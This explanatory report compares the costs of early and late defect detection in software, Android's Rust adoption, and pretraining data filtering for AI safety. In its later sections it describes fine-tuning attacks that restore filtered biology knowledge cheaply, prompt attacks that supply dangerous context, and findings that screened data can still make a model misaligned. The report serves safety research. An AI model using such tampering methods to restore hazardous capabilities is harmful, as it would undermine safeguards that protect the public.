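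The 2018 report also estimates how total effort changed when teams added an early check called static analysis, in which a program looks for errors in code without running it. Nichols and colleagues compared each organisation's records with a model of the same projects without the tool. Quality improved modestly at all three organisations, while total effort fell at two and rose at the third. Early checking can therefore save money even when repair costs rise far less than Boehm claimed, but the saving depends on what the check costs and how much it finds. The comparison is partly hypothetical, since the projects without the tool existed only in the model.

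### Derek Jones's avionics project

Derek Jones analysed Organisation A's largest project on his blog. It ran for about six years with a team of 48 and produced nearly 800,000 lines of new and changed code for safety-critical avionics. Jones and Nichols (2021) explain in *The CESAW dataset* that the project covered the full course of development, including much of the requirements work, while many TSP teams mainly write code.

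Jones published two versions of his result. The square-root curve described earlier comes from his 2021 post on Shape of Code. A year earlier, Shape of Code's *Time-to-fix when mistake discovered in a later project phase* (2020) gave a different formula for the same project:

repair time ≈ e^√(number of phases)

Between one phase and four, repair time grows by a factor of 2.7 on this formula, compared with a factor of 2 on the square-root curve. Both posts give the formula without its fitted constants, so it shows the curve's shape more reliably than its steepness. On either curve, the growth is far below the classic ratios.

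In the earlier post's formula, the distance between phases explained just 6% of the variation in repair times across 7,503 fixes. Accounting for who made each fix raised this to 14%, and the slowest people took about twice as long as the fastest. Nearly three quarters of the fixes took less than ten minutes. Jones concluded that late discovery makes repairs take slightly longer, but that differences between people matter more.

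The average increase could be large despite the 6% figure, because repair times vary for so many reasons that even a tripling of the average could explain little of the variation between individual repairs. The average repair times for organisation A, which include this project's, do increase several-fold by the unit testing stage.

Neither Jones's analysis nor the 2018 report is an independent replication, because both use the SEI's repository and projects that followed TSP. They do help answer the objection that the projects Menzies and colleagues studied were too small to show the effect. The median project in that study lasted 61 days and had a team of six, whereas Boehm's curve came from large systems. Jones's project was large, long and safety-critical, and its repair times still grew only gradually.

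### What the 171 projects leave out

The data end before delivery, and the largest classic ratios are for defects found after it. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases well before delivery. One version of Boehm's curve rises 40-fold by acceptance testing, and another rises 100-fold before delivery for large projects. If those curves described modern projects, the 171 projects should show at least the start of the increase.

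This is a good answer to anyone who relies on Boehm's curve, but it doesn't cover costs that only begin at release, such as getting a fix to every customer or making up for harm the defect has already done. The 2018 report has almost nothing on these costs either. Organisation B logged only two repairs after release, which took 100 and 422 minutes. Both took far longer than the average repair at review, but two defects are too few to estimate a ratio.

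Another data set does cover mistakes that reached users. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) collected 212 defects that had survived review and release in 35 software projects. The median gap between the original change and the repair was 88 days. The paper estimated that 125 of the repairs would take under 15 minutes and only 35 would take more than an hour. The original programming tasks were harder, with 88 in the slowest category. The paper doesn't report how long the repairs would have taken on the first day, but its difficulty estimates still show that many defects remain easy to fix after months in use.

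Menzies and colleagues also didn't separate serious defects from trivial ones, although earlier evidence suggests that the rise in cost is flatter for trivial ones. They argue that expensive outliers would show up in the upper percentiles if they were common. But a disastrous defect that turns up once in a hundred repairs could account for most of the total cost without changing the 90th percentile.

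TSP itself may also have flattened the curve. Its teams review their own work and inspect each other's, and they removed 44% of the defects in the study before coding began. The paper describes TSP in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Near the start, it says the process doesn't change a project much and simply offers a better way to log the work. In the discussion of limits, it calls TSP a mature process meant mainly to reduce risk, and makes no claim about projects that work differently. If the second description is right, early checking by careful teams may partly explain the flat curve.

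The paper also discloses a conflict of interest. Two of its authors worked for the SEI, which developed and promotes TSP, and TSP licensing helped fund the research. It isn't obvious which result would have suited the SEI. It could use a flat curve to promote TSP as a way to avoid expensive late repairs, but a flat curve also weakens the usual reason for paying for a process that finds defects early.

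### When late repairs stay cheap

Menzies and colleagues offer several hypotheses, which they did not test, for why the effect was missing. It may be a relic of the punch-card era, appear in some projects but not others, or occur only in very large systems. Modern ways of working may also prevent it by encouraging teams to revise old code, and modern tools make large revisions easier.

Several of the explanations involve the time and expense of changing a system and running it again. In the 1970s, a programmer might wait hours to find out whether a correction worked. By the time of the study, Facebook was sending out a new 1.5-gigabyte version of its entire program every day, which took 30 minutes. Menzies and colleagues contrast this with an aircraft carrier, where a bad decision about the basic design may be too expensive to reverse, so the delayed issue effect may still hold. The ship's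 radar display software, however, can change often, as long as its connections to the rest of the ship are well defined.

The 2018 report gives similar advice about the order of checks. If system testing needs expensive equipment, teams should run static analysis first, so that they don't waste time on that equipment finding errors a cheap tool could have caught. Otherwise, the report describes advantages to running static analysis after system testing, partly because developers who rely on it may put less effort into other checks.

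A simple formula shows why the cost of re-running matters so much. Let d be the cost of diagnosing a defect, b the cost of changing and rebuilding the system, v the cost of checking it again, and k the number of attempts before the repair works. The cost of the repair is then:

r = d + k(b + v)

Suppose diagnosing a defect costs $2,000 and repairing it takes three attempts. If rebuilding and checking cost $500 per attempt, the total is $3,500. If they cost $1 million per attempt, the total is just over $3 million, even though the defect is no harder to understand.

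For AI developers, b varies widely with the kind of repair. Rewriting the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation takes minutes, and a short round of fine-tuning uses a small fraction of the computing power of pretraining. Repeating pretraining is closer to redesigning the aircraft carrier. The cost of checking also varies. An automated test suite can run again overnight, while a new round of attacks by outside experts may take weeks. Finding a defect late therefore raises the cost steeply only if the repair means repeating an expensive stage or evaluation that an earlier discovery would have avoided.

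The TSP records would miss much of this cost because they count only people's time. Menzies and colleagues recognise that time and money can diverge when a repair needs expensive tools, but Nichols knew of no frequent use of such tools in these projects. In AI, time and money often diverge. An engineer might spend an hour correcting training examples and then start a training run that takes thousands of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). A TSP log would record only the engineer's hour.

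Cheap repairs can also lead a company to test less carefully. In a reply to a reader on Shape of Code, Derek Jones noted that internet connections solve the problem of updating devices but tempt companies to ship before testing fully. A company that does this may spend less on testing and repairs while more defects reach its users.

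## Android's move to memory-safe languages

The 171 projects show how long people took to repair existing defects. Google instead tried to keep one class of defect out of new code in Android, its phone operating system. From about 2019, the Android team moved new work into programming languages that prevent most memory-safety bugs. The before-and-after figures Google has since published are good evidence that prevention made Android safer, but much weaker evidence about what the change cost.

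### How Rust prevents memory bugs

A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, for example by running past the end of a list or using data it has already discarded. Attackers can use such bugs to steal data or take over a device.

In C and C++, programmers are largely responsible for avoiding these memory mistakes themselves. Rust is a newer language for the same kind of low-level work. Its compiler, the tool that turns written code into a program, checks for many of these mistakes, so programmers can learn of them before anyone else sees the code. Each piece of data in Rust has one owner, and the program frees the memory when that owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but the compiler rejects code that might use it after the owner is gone, or change it in one place while another is reading it. The running program also checks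 that a position in a list exists before reading it.

Some tasks, such as controlling hardware, need operations that the compiler can't check. Programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe". *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that these blocks hold about 4% of Android's Rust code. A mistake in an unsafe block can still cause a memory bug. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) describes several that Microsoft researchers found in Rust's standard library with an AI-powered scanner. Code written entirely in safe Rust could trigger some of them.

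### Why Google looked beyond testing

Memory-safety bugs have been known since 1972. Google's white paper *Secure by Design* (2024) notes that they are still widespread, despite half a century of efforts to make older languages safer. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) describes how the industry first patched these bugs as they were discovered, then added defences that made them harder to exploit, and later searched for bugs before attackers could find them.

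The main way to search for vulnerabilities is fuzzing, which feeds a program unexpected inputs to make it fail. Google (2024) reported that its fuzzing service for open-source software had helped people find and fix more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects. But teams typically needed constant pressure to run the tests and deal with the results, and heavily fuzzed code still contained vulnerabilities.

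Google did not rewrite all its old code. Its argument was that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that older code gets safer with time. If the average vulnerability lasts λ years, the density in code of age t is:

density at age t = density when new × e^(−t/λ)

Google's simulation used an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years. At that rate, half the vulnerabilities are gone after about 1.7 years, and new code has 7.4 times as many per line as five-year-old code. With lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software, the ratio is 3.4. In both cases, rewriting code brings less benefit as the code ages, and total vulnerabilities can fall while most of the system is still in C and C++.

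Vulnerabilities in old code usually disappear because somebody finds and fixes them, not through age alone. Google's case for preventing vulnerabilities in new code therefore depends on continuing to detect them in old code.

### What the figures measure

The table combines Google's figures from 2024 and 2025. The first two rows show how Android changed over time, and the others compare C and C++ with Rust.

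| Measure | Before, or in C and C++ | After, or in Rust | Mainly measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory-safety share of Android vulnerabilities | 76% (2019) | 24% (2024), under 20% (2025) | Safety |
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per year | 223 (2019) | 36 (2024, projected from 27 by September) | Safety |
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | About 1,000 | 0.2 | Safety |
| Revisions before a change is accepted | – | About 20% fewer | Cost |
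| Time a change spends in code review | – | About 25% less | Cost |
| Medium and large changes rolled back | – | About a quarter of the C++ rate | Cost and reliability |

The 2019 count comes from The Hacker News (2025). In a rollback, the team withdraws a change because it caused an unexpected problem. Rollbacks create rework and can delay other teams, so they belong mostly under cost. They are also a sign of poor quality, but the problem may have nothing to do with security.

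In the cost identity given at the start, Rust lowers n, the number of defects introduced, and so cuts both repair and harm costs. None of the figures is in money, so they don't show how large that saving is. Even the 25% figure for review time is hard to convert, because Vander Stoep's chart has no units and time in review could mean hours of work or days spent waiting for a colleague. Only a cut in hours of work would directly save on salaries.

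### Did vulnerabilities really fall?

The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell by 84% between 2019 and 2024, so the fall in their share of the total was not due only to other kinds becoming more common. The 223 in 2019 were 76% of the total, which implies about 293 vulnerabilities altogether, 70 of them with other causes. The 2024 figures imply a total of about 150, with 114 from other causes. Vulnerabilities with other causes therefore rose by about 60%, and the total fell by only about half. Growth in the code might account for the rise, since Google's simulation, which used numbers similar to Android's, assumed that the code doubles every six years.

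Vulnerability counts also depend on how hard people look. Google attributes a small increase in memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2023 partly to an unusually high number of reports that year. Monthly totals vary even more. Android's updates fixed 25 vulnerabilities in October 2026 and more than 200 in November (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* and *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Such a large increase in one month is unlikely to reflect a sudden change in code quality.

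AI tools may make comparisons between years harder still. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports Google's finding that the vulnerabilities AI discovers are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. If AI tools keep finding flaws that people missed for years, old code may be less safe than the decay formula implies. The share is less sensitive than the count to a general increase in searching, but it still changes if the new tools find some kinds of flaw better than others.

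### How much safer is Rust code?

The density figures are the most striking but also the least precise, because the Rust figure is based on one bug in about 5 million lines of code. The bug was in an image-reading library, and Google fixed it before release. With only one bug, a standard 95% confidence interval allows a true density as high as 1.1 per million lines. Even at that density, the C and C++ figure would be about 900 times higher.

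The figure for C and C++ is more uncertain. Vander Stoep puts it at "closer to 1,000" vulnerabilities per million lines, based on historical data, but doesn't explain which code or years the data covers. At that density, five million lines would contain 5,000 vulnerabilities, or more than 22 years' worth at the 2019 rate. Android probably has more than five million lines of C and C++, so the figure may include bugs that never reached a public bulletin, or come from unusually risky parts of the system. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws.

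Another flaw appeared a month after Vander Stoep's estimate. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) describes a mistake in unsafe Rust code in Binder, the driver that Android's components use to communicate, and rates it as high severity. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* plays it down as a bug that can only cause crashes, though the official rating is based on an attacker also being able to read and alter data. The announcement of the flaw also covered more than 150 vulnerabilities in C code.

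None of this comes close to eliminating the difference between the languages. If C and C++ really had only 10 memory bugs per million lines, a hundredth of Google's figure, that would still be 50 times the estimate for Rust. The claim that Rust greatly reduces memory bugs is therefore much more certain than the exact ratio.

### Were the projects and engineers comparable?

The review and rollback figures for Rust and C++ come from changes made in the same years, which avoids comparing today's Rust with C++ from a decade ago. Google also grouped changes by size and included only those by its own Android developers, many of whom work in both languages.

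But the changes may still differ in difficulty. Much of Android's C++ is old, and programmers who edit it have to work around decisions made years ago. Rust code is more often part of a new component. Google (2022) lists early Rust projects such as a new ultra-wideband radio system and Android's virtualization framework, which are sensitive, low-level components, so Google didn't simply save Rust for easy work. But changes to a new component might need less review in any language, and the published comparison doesn't separate changes by the age of the surrounding code.

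The engineers who chose Rust first may also have been unusually skilled or keen. If that explained the whole difference in rollback rates, the difference should have shrunk as more engineers adopted the language. But Rust's rollback rate kept falling as its use grew. A stronger test would compare the same engineer's changes in both languages, on components of similar age.

### The costs outside the comparison

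Learning Rust takes time that figures on finished changes don't include. Vander Stoep suspects that reviews of Rust code became much faster between 2023 and 2024 because the team had gained experience, which would mean the first years were less productive. Google has built a Rust course and is adding a section on unsafe code, but neither its 2024 post nor Vander Stoep's gives the hours that staff spent on training. Google also paid for tools that let Rust and C++ work together, and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million. It did not have to pay to invent the language, which began at Mozilla.

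Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* shows what switching can involve. The team wanted to replace one risky component of a phone's modem, the code that reads replies from the internet's address system. It chose an existing Rust library, then had to adapt it to run without an operating system and bring in more than 30 other packages. The result took up 371 kilobytes, acceptable on this modem but possibly too much for smaller devices. Tests then showed that the phone used more power and ran more slowly because the build process had replaced the modem's fast memory routines with generic ones. A one-line script fixed the problem. The account gives no figure for staff time, so readers can't tell whether the project paid for itself.

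Rewriting old code in memory-safe languages may be getting cheaper. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes how Google used AI, with human oversight, to translate an image-processing library from C to Rust without making the library slower. If such rewrites become routine, replacing old code may be worthwhile more often than Google assumed in 2024.

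### The testing that continued

Google kept testing its code and made existing C++ safer, so the fall in vulnerabilities isn't due to Rust alone. It acknowledges that Android did better than its simulation predicted, potentially because of parallel work on the older code. A later Google post, quoted in Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?*, describes how the company added automatic bounds checks to existing C++ programs, including Chrome.

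Prevention and detection worked together on the one Rust bug behind the density estimate. The compiler didn't stop the bug, because the mistake was in unsafe code. But Android's memory allocator, the software that hands out memory to programs, surrounds large blocks with zones that programs can't access. The bug hit one of these zones and caused a crash instead of silently corrupting data. The crash made the bug impossible to exploit on devices with that allocator and helped engineers notice it.

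Boehm and Basili couldn't tell how much testing a company could skip if it programmed better, and Google has only a partial answer. It expects to use less fuzzing but to get more from it, because small, isolated pieces of code are easier to test thoroughly. Chrome's tool for making QR codes used to run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits the damage from a bug. Once the tool was in Rust, Google removed the sandbox and the tool ran 20 times faster. This is a saving from prevention, but in only one component, and Google says it has no definitive answer for Android as a whole.

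### Why Google could measure the change

Engineers broadly agree on what memory safety means, and they can examine a flaw to establish whether the program accessed memory it shouldn't have. Many kinds of AI misbehaviour are harder to classify. Flattery, for example, varies in degree, and two testers could reasonably disagree about how much praise counts as a defect. Narrower problems, such as whether a model can answer a fixed set of questions about pathogens, are easier to define.

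Google also knew what caused the bugs. C and C++ allow memory bugs that safe Rust rules out, so the company could predict which code would have fewer of them and then check. In AI, the same bad behaviour can enter at several stages of training. A developer that changes all of them at once and sees an improvement won't know which change to pay for again. It also has no equivalent of Rust's compiler that would reject every model with the behaviour.

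Finally, outsiders can count Android's vulnerabilities. Android (2026) publishes bulletins with details of each one, and ThreatDown notes that Google's analysis drew on these bulletins, which include both flaws found internally and those that outside researchers report for a reward. Lines of code are also a natural unit for comparing languages. AI labs can publish failure rates too, but a rate depends on the prompts, the tools the model can use and the number of attempts, so figures from different labs or different years are comparable only if the tests are. To repeat Google's comparison, labs would need to record results from the same test before and after a change in training.

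Dangerous knowledge comes closest to meeting these conditions, because a developer can trace much of it to particular kinds of text and test for it with the same questions each time.

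## Removing dangerous biology from pretraining data

A developer that doesn't want a model to know about a dangerous subject can remove documents on it before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most detailed public tests of this approach. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, or the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their filter kept much of the targeted knowledge out of a model, and it would be much harder for attackers to undo than safeguards added after training. Filtering took little computing by one measure and a fair amount by another. The experiment doesn't show that a developer who filters can safely test less.

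The researchers tested models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as modified viruses and bioterrorism. The answers are harmless in themselves but come from the same fields as dangerous information, so the researchers call them proxy knowledge. The researchers didn't measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### A keyword list and a small classifier

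The first stage of the filter is a keyword search. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had labelled as containing proxy knowledge. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". Any document with at least two terms from this list goes to the second stage. The other 92% of pretraining documents stay in the corpus without further review.

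The second stage is a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It scores each section of a document from 0 to 1, and the filter removes the document if any section scores above 0.0105. This threshold is very cautious. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed about 2% of documents from the last part of training instead of about 5%.

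The researchers then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more examples of instructions, a form of midtraining the researchers call annealing. The "strong" filter removed everything the keyword search flagged, without using the classifier. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier during annealing.

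| | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Annealing documents removed | 0% | 4.96% | 9.36% |
| Biology score, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Biology score, options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| Average on four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Random guessing would score 25% on both biology tests. Both filtered models scored close to that when the researchers hid the options and measured how likely each model was to produce each possible answer. On the multiple-choice version, the weak filter removed only half of the baseline's advantage over guessing.

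Some of what remained may be test-taking skill. On the original benchmark, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers had already dropped 405 questions that three other models answered correctly from the answer choices alone, but subtler clues may remain.

The filtered models showed no overall loss of general ability. Their average score rose by nearly two points with the weak filter and fell by half a point with the strong one. Most of the rise came from a single reading test, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering improves a model.

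The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. In a test set that included web pages, the keyword search caught 98% of the documents with proxy knowledge, but fewer than half of those it flagged contained any. Even the weak filter removed an article on oil prices and another on a cancelled basketball tournament, both of which mentioned COVID-19.

### How hard the filter is to undo

Filtering has the clearest advantage when someone tries to put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

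They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology papers the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred. The claim that filtering is over ten times more resistant than post-training methods comes from this comparison.

The attack uses only about one token for every 1,800 in the model's original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the data to be the harder part. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be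 harder to collect.

That obstacle is much weaker for specialised biology models. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, then restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so undoing the filter might become expensive for much larger models.

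According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to release a model's weights. Filtering alone is a weak justification when an attack costs $80, because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A company that keeps its weights private can restrict fine-tuning and block dangerous answers, so it has less need for filtering that resists tampering.

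### The cost in two units

O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering added 0.83% to the computation used in training. They counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual calculations that a chip performs. One full training run took about 3.14 × 10²² of them. For their most expensive setup, which used the classifier throughout, the filtering costs were:

| Job | FLOPs | Share of training |
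| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling and generating examples with Llama | 1.78 × 10²⁰ | 0.57% |
| Training the classifier | 0.06 × 10²⁰ | 0.02% |
| Running the classifier on the corpus | 0.77 × 10²⁰ | 0.25% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |

The paper reports this total, which is slightly higher than the sum of the jobs it lists. The total excludes the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors.

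The paper also reports that filtering used 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or about 2,880 GPU-hours (80 × 36). Training one model took about 15,632 GPU-hours, so filtering used 18% as many GPU-hours as training. It would be 14% for a 20,000 GPU-hour training run, the size of a comparable experiment discussed later.

The two figures differ by a factor of 22 because FLOPs measure arithmetic, while GPU-hours measure how long the chips were in use. During training, each chip performed about 558 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 2,880 GPU-hours would allow 5.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 22 times what the whole filtering pipeline needed, so the chips must have spent most of the time idle or running far below their training speed. The paper doesn't explain why. The chips may have been idle while the keyword search ran or documents loaded, and the classifier may have been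 too small to use their full capacity.

A lab that rents chips by the hour would pay about 18% as much for filtering as for training one model. At $4 per GPU-hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume, filtering would cost about $11,500 and training about $62,500. The 0.83% figure is closer to what filtering could cost if engineers made the pipeline as efficient as training.

Neither figure includes the cost of the expert labels. The $200,000 spent on WMDP is more than 17 times the estimated price of the filtering run. O'Brien and colleagues didn't have to pay it, because another team had already built the datasets, but a lab filtering a new subject might have to. WMDP supplied both the papers used to build the filter and the questions used to test it, so the same spending went towards both prevention and evaluation.

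Reuse makes filtering much cheaper per model. If filtering takes F GPU-hours, training takes T, and the developer trains N models on the filtered corpus, then:

filtering cost as a share of training = F ÷ (N × T)

With F at 2,880 and T at 15,632, the share falls from 18% for one model to 3.7% for five and 1.8% for ten. It also falls as models get larger, because filtering costs depend on the amount of text, while training costs depend on the amount of text multiplied by the number of parameters. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, the share would be about 1.8% even if the developer used the corpus only once.

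Developers already reuse filters. OpenAI used an existing filter to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025, according to documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Developers still have to check new documents, though, and a filter for biology won't find instructions for hacking.

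Stricter filtering may also bring diminishing returns. In one of Maiwald and colleagues' medium-sized models, excluding only proteins from viruses that infect humans removed 0.11% of the data. Excluding all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 42 times as many entries but reduced performance on viruses only 1.6 times as much. The wider filter did no measurable harm elsewhere, so it may still be worth using. A developer deciding what to fund next should compare that 60% larger loss with what another round of testing would find.

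### When the filter is wrong

A filter that removes too much text costs far less to correct than one that removes too little, because the developer can train the finished model on the missing text. Maiwald and colleagues' results on attackers restoring lost knowledge suggest that this can be cheap, since the developer would do much the same thing. In their experiment, this training slightly lowered performance on non-viral proteins.

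If the filter misses dangerous documents, the model learns from them. The developer can then add a post-training safeguard, which may be easy to remove, or correct the filter and train again. Retraining O'Brien and colleagues' model from scratch would take another 15,632 GPU-hours. Repeating only the annealing stage would take about 1,400, but the new model would keep whatever it had learned from the first 500 billion tokens.

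This risk can cost more than the filter itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a serious gap will force the developer to filter and train again. The expected cost is then:

2,880 + 0.10 × (2,880 + 15,632) ≈ 4,730 GPU-hours

For a model ten times as large, filtering takes the same amount of compute, but the expected compute for starting again rises to about 15,900 GPU-hours, more than five times what the first filtering run used. The 10% is invented, but the example shows why a developer should test a filter on small models before using it for a large one.

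More precise filters would keep more of the harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article could lose a technical passage and keep the rest. The study used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After token filtering, its largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text so poorly that an unfiltered model could match it with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger systems, although 1.8 billion parameters is still small.

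Another method lets developers decide after training which knowledge to remove. Normally, a company has to train two models if it wants one with virology knowledge for trusted scientists and one without it for the public. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) added small modules to a network and directed much of what it learned about each sensitive subject into a separate module. Deleting a module after training removes most of that knowledge. A single training run could replace five separately filtered models at a fifth of the training cost.

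Roland and colleagues' method also worked much better than filtering when some of the sensitive text was unlabeled. The developer still has to sort the data before training, but can decide which knowledge to remove after seeing the results of its evaluations. The researchers tested models of up to 5 billion parameters. As with filtering, a determined attacker with enough data could probably recover some of the removed knowledge.

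### Facts are easier to remove than habits

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, which suggests that early and late safeguards work best together. No combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

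This limits what filtering can do for AI systems that search the web. The researchers point out that a person who can find the information with a search tool may not need the model to find it. But a model might help that person understand the information or combine several sources, and a test of factual recall doesn't measure that kind of help.

Filtering also seems to work poorly on dispositions, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models from Maini and colleagues' safety pretraining project, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

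The researchers suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, so a model can't easily learn them once those documents are removed. A habit such as compliance requires no rare information, so a model can learn it from many kinds of text. The two models had only 1.7 billion parameters each, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

Filtering can also fail in later stages of training. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), from Google DeepMind, studied unwanted behaviours that a model picked up from example answers written by another model. One was confusion about the current date. Removing certain examples from the fine-tuning data didn't eliminate the confusion, but having a different model answer the same prompts did. The cause was therefore partly how the original model wrote its answers, which a filter looking for obvious mistakes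 about dates would miss. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed more generally that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Filtering still needs evaluation

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering made models clearly more resistant to tampering than late training did, but they didn't compare filtering with evaluation. They measured part of the prevention cost P in the cost identity and showed that one kind of defect became rarer. They didn't measure how much evaluation or repair the filter would save a developer.

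The researchers also relied on evaluation to show that the filter worked. By Maiwald and colleagues' reading, the four fine-tuning attacks on a model took only 34 GPU-hours (17 hours on two chips). But the researchers needed an unfiltered model for comparison, and training it took about 15,600 GPU-hours, more than five times as many as the filtering run. A lab wouldn't need a new comparison model for every release, but it would need one at some point to measure how much difference its filter makes.

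Testing a filter on its own isn't enough to show how well it will keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways Anthropic tried to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with specially written instructions. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. A model trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on questions about these weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. The smaller classifier worked better alone, which the researchers learned only by training and testing models.

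Even the better filter lowered the score on weapons questions only modestly, from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. That removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed half on multiple-choice biology questions, but the models and questions differed, so the comparison doesn't show which filter was better.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried another form of prevention. They trained models on biology papers rewritten to contain false information, expecting the errors to crowd out real knowledge. The false papers gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and on several tests they raised the models' scores. Without those tests, a developer could have kept paying for a safeguard with no clear benefit.

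OpenAI also combined filtering with demanding tests rather than relying on filtering alone. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before releasing it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web, which tested both main weaknesses of filtering. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level for biology.

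Outsiders can't tell whether other labs get good value from their filters. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune that the companies withhold these details because of competition and copyright concerns.

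## Experiments on when safety data is added and whether its effect lasts

Filtering training data can keep facts about pathogens out of a model, but it works poorly against behaviors such as deceiving users or helping with fraud. To change these behaviors, researchers add text to the training data, such as explanations of why something is harmful, examples of refusals, or accounts of AI systems that behave well. Several teams have added such text at different stages of training and compared the resulting models. These experiments are the closest AI equivalent of Boehm's curve because they show what a developer loses by adding the text late.

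These experiments give little support for the idea that safety becomes much more expensive the later it is added. In the experiment with the clearest cost figures, safety text added at the very end of base training worked almost as well as text added throughout. It is less clear how long such effects last. Some survive much later training, while others mostly disappear after training on fewer than 200 contrary examples.

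### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Maini and colleagues added the components of their safety pretraining method one at a time, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each finished model on school mathematics problems, then measured its attack success rate (the share of harmful requests it complied with) to see how well its refusals lasted.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after the mathematics |
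| --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of moderately harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on the most harmful text as well | 25.1% |
| With lessons on why such things are harmful as well | 20.0% |
| Full recipe, including warning tags | 8.4% |

Deleting all harmful text from the training data made the model less safe. According to the researchers, this happened because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

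Moving the warning tags from pretraining to fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from about 8% to about 30%. But timing may not explain the whole gap. The 8% matches the full recipe's score, so the model with early tags probably also trained on the rewritten text, refusals and lessons, which cut the rate by almost 19 points without any tags.

Before the training on mathematics, safety fine-tuning had brought all the models' scores close to zero, so a developer that tested them then would have seen no benefit from safety pretraining.

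### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of training

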